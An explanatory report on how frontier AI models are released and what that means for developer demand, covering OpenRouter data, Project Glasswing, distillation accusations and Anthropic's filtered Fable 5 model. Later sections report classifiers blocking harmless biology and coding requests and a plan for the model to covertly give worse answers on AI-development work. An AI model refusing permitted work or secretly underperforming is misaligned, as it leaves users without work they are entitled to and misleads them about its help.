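# Closed versus Open Release of Frontier AI Models and Its Effect on Developer Demand

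## What are the ways of releasing a frontier model, and how is developer demand measured?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build models at or near that level, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Each company decides, model by model, who may use its work and on what terms. It can keep a model on its own computers and sell access to it, or publish the model for anyone to copy. This choice determines what the developers and firms that build products on these models can buy, and whether they could later lose it.

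The most important thing a company publishes or withholds is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone with the weights and large enough machines can run the model without spending that money again.

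A closed model is one whose maker keeps the weights private. The public usually uses it through a chat application, while developers use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive answers. The seller charges by the token, a piece of text that is often only part of a word, with separate prices for input and output. According to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens in November 2025. At those prices, a request with 10,000 tokens of documents and a 1,000-token answer cost a little over two cents.

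### From internal use to open source

Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access to a model. Five arrangements cover most of what a customer meets.

The most restrictive option is internal use, where the company runs the model for its own research and outsiders see at most a paper about it. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of Flamingo, an image-and-text model that Google's DeepMind described in 2022.

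A company can also release a model only to partners it chooses. For example, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from the public over cybersecurity concerns and offered it to selected organisations under Project Glasswing (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

General availability means that any paying customer can use the model without individual approval. The maker normally adds safeguards, which are filters and refusals that block requests it considers dangerous. Claude Fable, which Anthropic sells through its API, is a current example. Anthropic still sees the traffic and can tighten a filter or close an account at any time.

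With an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which was released this way, ranked first by volume on the marketplace OpenRouter in the week of 5 October 2026, according to Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. Most firms that use such a model don't download the weights themselves, because specialised hosting companies run the model and sell access through their own APIs. Nagle and Yue counted 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3, an earlier open model, on OpenRouter in 2025, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5.

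A fully open-source release adds the training data and the code, under a licence that lets people use and change everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes its Olmo models this way. Olmo 3, released in November 2025, has at most 32 billion weights, many times fewer than the leading open-weight models.

People often use "open source" too broadly, for any model that can be downloaded. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without its training data and code, which most "open" releases leave out. Licences also vary. Meta's Llama models come with restrictive conditions and without training code, so Bengio and colleagues do not count them as open source. A developer can also publish a model's weights, data and code but restrict how people may use them, as the research collaboration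 BigScience did with BLOOM.

A researcher who wants to know what went into a model needs its training data, but a firm that only wants to run the model cheaply may not care whether the data is released. Nagle and Yue take the firm's view and treat open-weight models as "open", reasoning that free weights already let many hosts compete and push prices down.

### Why a company cannot take back published weights

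Every API request passes through servers that the seller controls, so the seller can cut off one customer or all of them within a minute by rejecting their keys. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists the power to block users at any time among the benefits of APIs, because it lets a company stop misuse. This power is also a risk for honest customers. In June 2026, for example, Claude Fable 5 was unavailable to Anthropic's customers for more than two weeks.

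Once a maker publishes a model's weights and other people hold copies, it cannot cut off access, see who runs the model or for what, or force anyone to install a corrected version. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, the main public library of models, can delete a file. Bengio and colleagues think this would stop many casual wrongdoers, though a determined person will find a copy saved or posted elsewhere. Licence terms do not help much either. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's open-weight models, although the licence forbade it.

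Customers benefit from this too, because a firm that keeps its own copy can use the same version for as long as it likes, whereas the model behind an API can change without notice. But the hardware is expensive. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running Llama 3.1 405B, then among the best open-weight models, took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before servers and electricity. Firms can instead rent machines or buy from a hosting company, which makes them dependent on a supplier again. However, when one model has 16 hosts, a firm that loses its supplier can get the same model from another.

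### Early history

AI companies tried most of these arrangements within about four years. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released a small version immediately and larger ones in May and August, watching for misuse in between, then released the full model in November. This became known as staged release. Bengio and colleagues still list it among a developer's options, because problems can be found before a model is widely available. GPT-2 was the last language model whose weights OpenAI published until its gpt-oss models of August 2025.

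In June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API and kept the weights private. Developers had to join a waiting list until November 2021. Meta chose a partly open release for LLaMA in February 2023, sending the weights to researchers who applied, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Within about a week, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, so people could get the model without applying. In July 2023, Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, and allowed most commercial use.

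### Four measures of demand

Developer demand is how much software developers and companies use models in their own products and work, as distinct from how much people use chat applications such as ChatGPT. Sellers rarely publish what their customers buy, so researchers estimate demand from tokens, spending, numbers of customers and downloads.

These measures can give very different results for the same market. Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and applications, runs a gateway through which its customers send requests to many models. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that in June 2026 open-weight models handled 29% of the gateway's tokens but accounted for under 4% of customers' spending through it. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) adds that roughly one in eight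 of the gateway's enterprise customers had at least one such model in production that month.

Token counts measure the volume of use, and platforms publish them more readily than any other measure. But a token counts the same whether a cheap model is sorting emails or an expensive one is checking a contract. Agents, which are programs that let a model use tools and work through a task in many steps, also raise the total by sending the model the same instructions repeatedly. The host caches these instructions and rereads them at a discount. In early 2025, DeepSeek charged 27 cents per million input tokens for new text and 7 cents for cached text. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied 380 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found that cached rereads rose from almost nothing in 2024 to between 40% and 50% of all tokens by April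 2026, so some of the growth in tokens is repetition. Token counts also include use that is free to the user, and Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026) estimated that free Chinese models made up about 10% of OpenRouter's traffic.

Spending is closer than token volume to what economists mean by demand, because it shows what customers will pay for. The two measures also differ among closed models. In mid-September 2026, OpenAI's two expensive models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 27% of the company's tokens on Vercel's gateway and 71% of the spending on its models there, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

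Falling prices, by contrast, make spending understate growth in use. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that spending rose 37% in July 2026 while the cost per token fell 13.6%. Token volume must therefore have grown by about 59% (1.37 ÷ 0.864).

Spending is also harder to observe. Nagle and Yue had to estimate it by multiplying tokens by the lowest posted price for each model. Borri and colleagues had records of actual payments and found that the price customers paid per token fell by about 30% over part of 2025. An earlier study that used posted prices had found almost no change over the same period. A company that runs open weights on its own machines pays no model seller, so its use does not appear in spending data.

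The number of customers using a model measures how widely it has spread, and it changes quickly. Jev, a specialised decision-making model from TypeSafe AI, reached almost 13% of paying teams on Vercel's gateway within a day of its launch. That is good evidence of curiosity but little evidence of lasting custom. A customer count also gives a weekend experiment the same weight as a large business, though usage varies widely. Among the accounts that Borri and colleagues studied, the median account was active on three days and used about 289,000 tokens in its lifetime, while the average was nearly 16 million. The average account also used more than five models, so adding up the customers of rival models would count many of them several times.

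Downloads are the usual measure of demand for open-weight models, and they at least include models that people run on their own hardware. Closed models have no downloads, so the figure cannot compare the two. It also does not show how much a model is used after it is downloaded. One download may be a test that nobody repeats or the start of a service with a million users, and an automated system may download the same file every time it restarts. Constellation Research similarly notes that downloads had long shown developers' interest in open models, but not whether that interest would lead to production use. Download rankings also mix models of very different sizes. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten text generators downloaded most from Hugging Face in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others.

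### OpenRouter and how far it represents the market

Much of the public evidence on developer demand comes from one company, OpenRouter, which launched in early 2023 and gives developers a single API for hundreds of models from competing makers. Developers can also name some models as fallbacks for others, according to *Demand for LLMs* (2025) by the economist Andrey Fradkin. OpenRouter passes on the host's price for each model and, as of November 2025, added a 5.5% fee when customers bought credit. Where several hosts offer the same model, it favours the cheaper ones by default.

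Researchers like OpenRouter because it offers both closed and open models and its *LLM Rankings* page publishes the number of tokens each model processes. Fradkin recorded a little over 250 billion tokens a day on the platform in April 2025. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives 210 trillion for the week that ended on 22 November 2026, roughly 120 times as many per day.

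Even so, OpenRouter handles only a small share of the market. Nagle and Yue put it at just under 1% in 2025. Borri and colleagues put it at about 2% in spring 2026, based on roughly 100 trillion tokens a month out of perhaps 5 to 7 quadrillion worldwide. Both figures are rough. The newer estimate's world total relies partly on Google's announcement that it processes 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month. Google has usually included its own products in such totals, so OpenRouter's share of developer demand alone may be higher. OpenRouter's volume has also grown about ninefold since that estimate, so 2% is now too low unless the rest of the market kept pace.

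The mix of customers is a bigger problem than the size of the sample. People come to OpenRouter to try many models, and they can switch between them more easily than a firm under contract with a single supplier can. Borri and colleagues warn that their data probably over-represent developers and sophisticated users. Many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or through a large cloud provider, so those purchases don't appear in OpenRouter's data. Journal du Net noted that OpenAI had not ranked first on the platform in twelve months, and took this as a sign that OpenAI's customers mostly use its own API.

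Nagle and Yue argue that this bias favours open models, so closed models must have an even larger share of the real market than they have on OpenRouter. But the data also leave out firms that run open weights privately, which would understate open-model use. Nagle and Yue reply that security-minded firms that contract directly with closed-model companies are missing too. That is plausible, but they have no count of either group, and they concede that fully measuring open-model use is close to impossible.

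OpenRouter's data are more reliable on the timing of changes in demand. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenRouter, found that use of open-weight models jumped when strong new ones such as DeepSeek V3 came out, and that the gains tended to last. These jumps show that developers who could switch easily did so. Customers with long contracts and software built around one model will probably switch more slowly and in smaller numbers.

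## Why do some companies hold back their best models while others publish the weights?

A company that sells access to its models gives up sales when it keeps the strongest one from most customers. Anthropic did this on 7 April 2026, when it offered Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 invited organisations through Project Glasswing. A week later, OpenAI announced a version of GPT-5.4 with stronger hacking abilities, for vetted users only. Anthropic cited cybersecurity concerns, and *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (April 2026) adds three commercial motives. Limiting access makes a model harder to copy, reduces the computing power it uses, and gives its maker an advantage over companies that build applications on other firms' models.

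### The danger of misuse

Mythos Preview is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. Defenders can repair these flaws, but attackers who find them first can use them to break into programs and computers. Filters struggle to tell defenders from attackers because a bank's engineer and a thief may send the model the same request. Anthropic's May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, stated that no developer, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

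Attackers certainly use the models they can get. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and other operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It is harder to know how much more harm Mythos would have enabled. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. But the security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), rejects the common view that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do.

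Withholding a model only delays the spread of its capabilities. Anthropic expected in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The delay therefore helps only if defenders use it to repair their software.

### What Glasswing's users found and fixed

By late May 2026 the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, an internet-infrastructure company, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, a model sold to the public. These firms were repairing their own code, and there is no public count of how many of the 10,000 flaws they have fixed.

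The public figures cover a separate effort in which Anthropic itself scans open-source programs, many of them maintained by volunteers. According to its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), its models had flagged 37,966 possible vulnerabilities by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 projects, most of them without outside review, and maintainers had released fixes for 629.

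Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, gives a much lower figure. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted 217 fixes, 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn in its ledger, the company's public list of individual findings. Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

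KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison, points out that the two counts use different definitions. The 629 are all the flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, while the 217 are only those that the ledger marks as "fixed". The broader count also rose faster, increasing by 208 in two months from the 421 fixes that Garrity (2026) noted on the dashboard in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

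Maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, though many reports were recent. In early September, the ledger listed 2,096 flaws that were known to maintainers but not fixed. By November there were 4,866, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Maintainers normally have 90 days before details become public.

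Poor reports also slow the work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, judged that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic described no vulnerability and that six described minor ones. Claude also overrates severity. Among the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had graded by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%.

Garrity adds that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and doubts that the danger was as great as the company suggested. The low number is weak evidence for that doubt, because a programme that warns maintainers before the public should leave attackers few chances to exploit the flaws.

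Early access probably helped large firms that could fix their own software. It did less for shared open-source software, which has few people to check reports and write fixes. Anthropic similarly said in May that verifying and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. Its business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic said they were fast largely because they were fixing their own code.

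### The fear of distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The trainer sends the stronger model many thousands of requests, saves the answers and adjusts the weaker model until it produces similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using distillation to build rival models.

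In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed these requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

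Lawfare reports that Anthropic wrote to American lawmakers about a further 28.8 million exchanges, which it traced to operators affiliated with Alibaba. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development. China rejects the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that many people also accuse the American companies of training on others' data without permission.

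The agencies infer the importance of distillation from its scale. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open-source model Olmo 3, disputes that inference. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he wrote that 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference to DeepSeek. He estimated that the other two laboratories had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which he thought could bring a meaningful improvement, since Olmo 3 used about 20 billion for the same kind of training. But he added that quantity is a crude measure, because answers from a strong model sometimes make the model trained on them worse.

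Lambert's main argument in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026) is that distillation matters less as companies rely more on reinforcement learning. Distilled answers are most useful in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate examples. The strongest models also go through a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training favours whatever scored well. The model being trained has to make these attempts itself, so a laboratory cannot buy them from Claude, and producing them takes most of the computing power.

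The agencies say that Moonshot AI extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, an open-weight model, but Lambert thought that Fable 5 had probably come out too late to have any effect. Moonshot may have taken the data and gained little from it, but the agencies have published no measurement that would settle this. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about the accusations in general. The advisory also gets its dates wrong, listing Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although Anthropic released it in September 2025.

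Rivals cannot distil a model they cannot access, but withholding it probably wouldn't hold them back for long. According to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, losing access to models such as Mythos or Fable would be a temporary setback, and it would hurt independent Chinese laboratories more than large technology companies. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise argues that distillation is far from the main source of Chinese progress. Fear of copying better explains a delay of some months than a permanent refusal to sell, and Lambert doubts that any leading company would give up its API over it.

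### Scarce computing power and the value of exclusive access

Anthropic was short of computing power in spring 2026. It limited how much customers could use Claude, especially at busy times, and later announced higher limits along with a deal for capacity from SpaceX. Mythos also seems expensive to run, since Anthropic charged five times as much for it as for Opus 4.6. Because Mythos had only a small group of customers, Anthropic could add more customers whenever it had spare capacity.

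A shortage of capacity alone does not explain the invitation list, however, because a seller can raise the price until demand falls to match supply. Anthropic instead chose organisations whose software many other people depend on, and it required the roughly 150 more it invited in June to meet its security standards first. Scarce capacity probably affected how quickly the programme grew more than who was in it.

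Exclusive access also has commercial value. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank on the first list, and within days the board of an Asian bank had asked its chief executive how the bank could join. Restricted access may weaken independent applications such as Cursor, a programming tool that lets customers switch between models from different companies. If Cursor can't offer the strongest model, some customers may move to the model maker's own tool, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

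This is plausible, but *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* has no sales figures to support it. Anthropic also gave up immediate sales by withholding Mythos from companies that would have paid for it. If Anthropic was right that rivals would catch up within a year, it had little time to profit from being the only supplier.

### Models that companies keep for themselves

Companies say little about the models that only their own staff use, so the evidence is mostly indirect. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said it had already used the model to find thousands of serious vulnerabilities, so its staff must have had access before any partner did. Anthropic has also scanned software with an early snapshot of the model.

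OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about seven months of testing and adjustment. Companies rarely publish such dates, so the usual delay between training and release is unknown.

A model can be valuable without being sold. Lambert writes that leading companies use internal models to generate training data for the ones they sell. He believes this is how Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, once outperformed the larger Opus. An internal model can be slow and expensive because it only has to produce the training data once, while the cheaper model can serve millions of customers.

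### What a company gains by publishing weights

A company that publishes weights can still charge for its own API, but it has to compete with other hosts. In return, the company may gain more users and learn from what they do. It can also earn money from related products, such as cloud computing, support or chips.

Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to measure this trade-off in *Competing for the Future of AI*, a University of Florida paper. They studied 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. Each model's openness score, O, is the average of six marks of 0, 0.5 or 1, covering the weights, the licence, the training data, the architecture, and how freely others can adapt and run the model. Quality, q, comes from benchmark tests and also lies between 0 and 1, with a median of 0.169 and a maximum of 0.575. They measure adoption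 by counting how many developers build on each model on Hugging Face in a month.

Their model has two stages. The company first decides how open to make its model. Developers then choose among the available models, or choose none, according to quality, openness and the cost of use. From the data, Jamison and Yu estimate how a small increase in openness changes a model's odds of adoption, meaning its share of developers divided by the share who choose none of the models. For each unit of O, the logarithm of the odds changes by:

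6.453 − 14.923 × q

This is positive when q is below about 0.43, so more openness attracts developers to weaker models and deters them from using the strongest ones. Jamison and Yu suggest, but have not tested, that the strongest models are too large for many developers to run themselves, which makes the freedom to adapt them less useful.

When a company decides how open to make its model, it weighs two benefits against a cost. A more open model attracts more developers, who bring in revenue now, for example from cloud services. They also help improve the next model, because the company learns from their adaptations, bug reports and published data. Jamison and Yu estimate that 100 more developers raise the next model's quality by about 0.05. The cost is that openness helps imitators and competitors, and Jamison and Yu assume that each further step toward openness adds more to this cost than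 the last. The company should keep opening its model until the next small step would cost more than it brings in, now and later.

A company might have a model of median quality that 100 out of 1,000 developers use. If it replaces the model's custom licence, which scores 0.5, with a standard open-source licence, which scores 1, one of the six marks rises by half a point, so O rises by 0.083. The odds of adoption then rise by 39%, which brings in about 34 more developers.

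The dollar figures here are invented. Suppose each new developer brings in $1,000, and the looser licence costs the company $80,000 in lost fees and help to rivals. The company is $46,000 worse off at first, but the 34 new developers also raise the next model's quality by 0.017. If each 0.01 of quality is worth $30,000 in later profit, the company gains another $51,000 and ends up $5,000 ahead. If each 0.01 is worth less than about $27,000, it should keep the custom licence. For a model with a quality of 0.575, the same change would lower the odds by 16% and lose about 15 developers, so the company would be worse off now and later.

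Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half its cost, and conclude that companies publish weights mainly for long-term gain. Of the four main model families, only Alibaba's Qwen had a short-term gain statistically distinguishable from zero.

These estimates depend heavily on assumptions. Jamison and Yu could not observe the cost of openness, so they inferred it from the companies' choices, assuming those choices were the most profitable ones. They first set the immediate value of each adopter at 2.5, in the model's own units, but in the next step they estimated it at 0.03. When they fed that estimate back into the first step and repeated the process, the results did not settle. All 95 models had published weights, so the quality limit of 0.43 applies to how open an open-weight model should be, not to when a company should keep its weights private.

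*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer et al., 2025) analyzes a theoretical case in which one company makes a general model, another adapts it to a particular field, and the two share the revenue. Openness makes adaptation cheaper, but the first company can't charge as much and has to rely more on gains to its reputation. If its model is weak, it benefits from partial openness because the adapted version earns more, but if the model is strong enough to sell by itself, the company prefers to keep it closed. The paper gives the example of Google, which sells access to its best models and publishes the weights of weaker ones.

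### Chinese laboratories, Nvidia and Meta

The theory fits the Chinese laboratories fairly well, since their models have generally trailed the best American ones. Alibaba sells access to Qwen through its large cloud business, so developers who start with the free weights may become paying customers. DeepSeek sells its own API. Open weights also let customers who don't want to send data to China run the model themselves or use an American host. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave other motives in a 2024 interview, saying that the advantage of a closed model is temporary and that openness helps attract talented staff.

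Nvidia has a simpler commercial motive, because it makes most of its money from the chips that run AI models. It publishes the weights of its Nemotron models along with much of their training data. Companies that adapt or run these models need hardware, which they often buy from Nvidia. Open models also make Nvidia less dependent on a few large buyers, some of which, including Google, design their own chips.

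Meta made a similar case for openness. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that selling access to AI models was not Meta's business model. The company earns its money from advertising, so publishing Llama cost it little revenue, and outside developers might improve technology that Meta used in its own products.

Meta then became more cautious. In July 2025 Zuckerberg cited safety risks and wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026 it launched a new model, Muse Spark, and kept the weights private.

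According to the theory, a company closes its models once they are good enough to sell. That fits Meta's ambitions better than its position in 2025, since Llama 4 had disappointed developers only three months before Zuckerberg's statement. Jamison and Yu's estimates suggest another explanation. They found no clear short-term gain for Meta from openness, so its policy depended on later benefits that were hard to measure. Meta was also spending far more on AI by 2025, so it had more to lose by sharing the results with competitors.

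## What do ordinary customers get when the strongest model is withheld?

For nine weeks after Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to invited organisations, the strongest model ordinary customers could buy from the company was Claude Opus, the tier below. On 9 June Anthropic put the stronger tier on general sale with some of its abilities blocked. The new model has two names, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is available to anyone who pays, while Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards removed and went only to vetted users. An Anthropic spokesperson said in Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use* that the difference was "not what the model can do, but what our safeguards will allow".

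Anthropic has kept this pairing, releasing Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, each on the same day as the matching Mythos. The public no longer waits two months longer than vetted users for the stronger model, but it still gets no help on certain subjects. Fable and Mythos cost the same. In June the price was $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, about twice that of Opus and less than half that of Mythos Preview. Since November it has been $8 and $40.

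### How a blocked request reaches a weaker model

Smaller AI systems called classifiers check what customers send to Fable and what it writes back. At launch they looked for content about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When a classifier detects one of these, another model answers instead and the user sees a notice. At launch that model was Claude Opus 4.8. With the current version, blocked biology requests go to the newer Opus 5 and cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

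When a model refuses a prompt, most of Anthropic's own applications switch to another Claude model automatically, but developers who use the API have to set this up. According to Aesop Academy (2026), the API returns a successful response with a label showing that the model refused. If the developer has switched on the fallback option, the API sends the same prompt to another Claude model, and Anthropic refunds the cost of caching the prompt. Without that option, software that checks only for error codes could mistake the refusal for a finished answer. A block can also ruin a long task. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5 scored zero on every task in which a safeguard intervened.

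Filters struggle to tell defenders from attackers, so Anthropic blocks harmful requests, ambiguous ones and some that are probably harmless. It calls this last group a safety margin, because a user who gets slightly past the filter should still reach nothing dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Anthropic tightened the filter further on 1 July, when Fable returned after a US government order had taken it offline. A new classifier blocked the technique that prompted the order in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests.

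### How much legitimate work the filters stop

At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes both dangerous and harmless requests, and it doesn't show which users are affected. Someone who writes accounting software may never see a block, while a biologist may see one in every session.

In a small outside test in June, seconds0 put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions, 15 from each of eight academic subjects, to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus answered all 120, while Fable's classifier blocked 43, spread unevenly across the subjects. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. It blocked all 15 high-school biology questions but only 11 of the 15 on virology, which is presumably closer to what Anthropic was worried about. The test leaned heavily towards the life sciences, so its overall block rate of 36% does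 not show how often customers would be blocked in everyday use.

Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked. It said in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that building a more precise filter first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results now mostly go through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design do not. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was still not usable for professional biology research.

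Cybersecurity followed a similar course. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September version let users look for vulnerabilities in source code but not write exploits, and Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions. The filters still triggered more readily than those on Opus 5. With Fable 5.2, cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Compounding these reductions suggests that cybersecurity blocks are at about a sixth of their summer level and biology blocks at about a tenth. These estimates are rough because Anthropic measured the changes on different products. The percentages also don't show how many of the remaining blocks affect legitimate work.

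Outside the blocked subjects, customers lose very little. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and the withheld Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The loss falls mainly on security and biology professionals, because Fable refuses most biology research and penetration testing, in which a firm hires someone to attack its own systems. These professionals can apply to Anthropic for access to Mythos. Companies on the Claude Enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.2 without applying, through Claude Security, which scans their code and monitors it as it changes. They get the model's findings but cannot direct it freely.

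The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defended the launch by arguing that the alternative to Fable was Opus, not Mythos. A customer who falls back to Opus in 5% of cases is better off than one who uses Opus all the time. This is a good argument for most customers, who could also stay with Opus on the same terms as before, but it doesn't help a virologist, whose work Fable passes to Opus almost every time.

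### The dispute over AI-development work

The fiercest protest in June was about a further safeguard that affected hardly anyone. The 319-page system card, the safety document that came with Fable 5, disclosed that the model would give worse answers to requests for help developing frontier AI, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. In these cases, Fable would neither tell the user nor hand the request to Opus.

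*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording. Anthropic planned to alter the customer's prompt, use steering vectors (which shift the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), or apply a small amount of extra training to change the model's behaviour. It expected these measures to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The company said it feared speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards, and that its terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models.

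Researchers objected most to the secrecy. If Fable gives a poor answer about a training method, a researcher can't tell whether the method is bad or Anthropic has weakened the model. Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling" in Goldman (2026), *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. But in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he wrote that Anthropic was within its rights to use the visible filters, however frustrating, and asked why it had not built one for AI research too.

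Others objected to the curb itself. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic was letting its own staff use its top model for frontier research while promising to sabotage anyone else who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, said that concentrating these abilities slows scientific progress. Constantin (2026) noted in *Claude Fable 5 curbs* that Anthropic had aimed the restrictions at Chinese laboratories, but the loudest complaints came from the West.

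Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and said that requests of this kind would now go visibly to an Opus model. It explained that it had hidden the safeguard because a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. Users can work around a visible filter more easily, so it has to cover more, and LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* reports that the company expected more false alarms as a result. The change met Lambert's objection but not Howard's, since outsiders still couldn't use Fable for the work.

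In November Anthropic went further and limited the model itself. While training Fable 5.2, it held back gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving language model design and writing efficient low-level programs for AI chips. The company says that Fable 5.2 is roughly level with Opus 5.5 in these areas and that ordinary programming did not suffer. Unlike the June safeguard, this limit does not depend on the request, but customers again get weaker help without a notice. Mythos 5.2 is the same model, so vetted customers face the same limit.

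Howard's complaint has, if anything, become stronger. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, which evaluates AI models, tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR also estimated that AI was making Anthropic's research about 1.9 times as fast, based on a different model that the company uses internally.

### Thirty days of stored data

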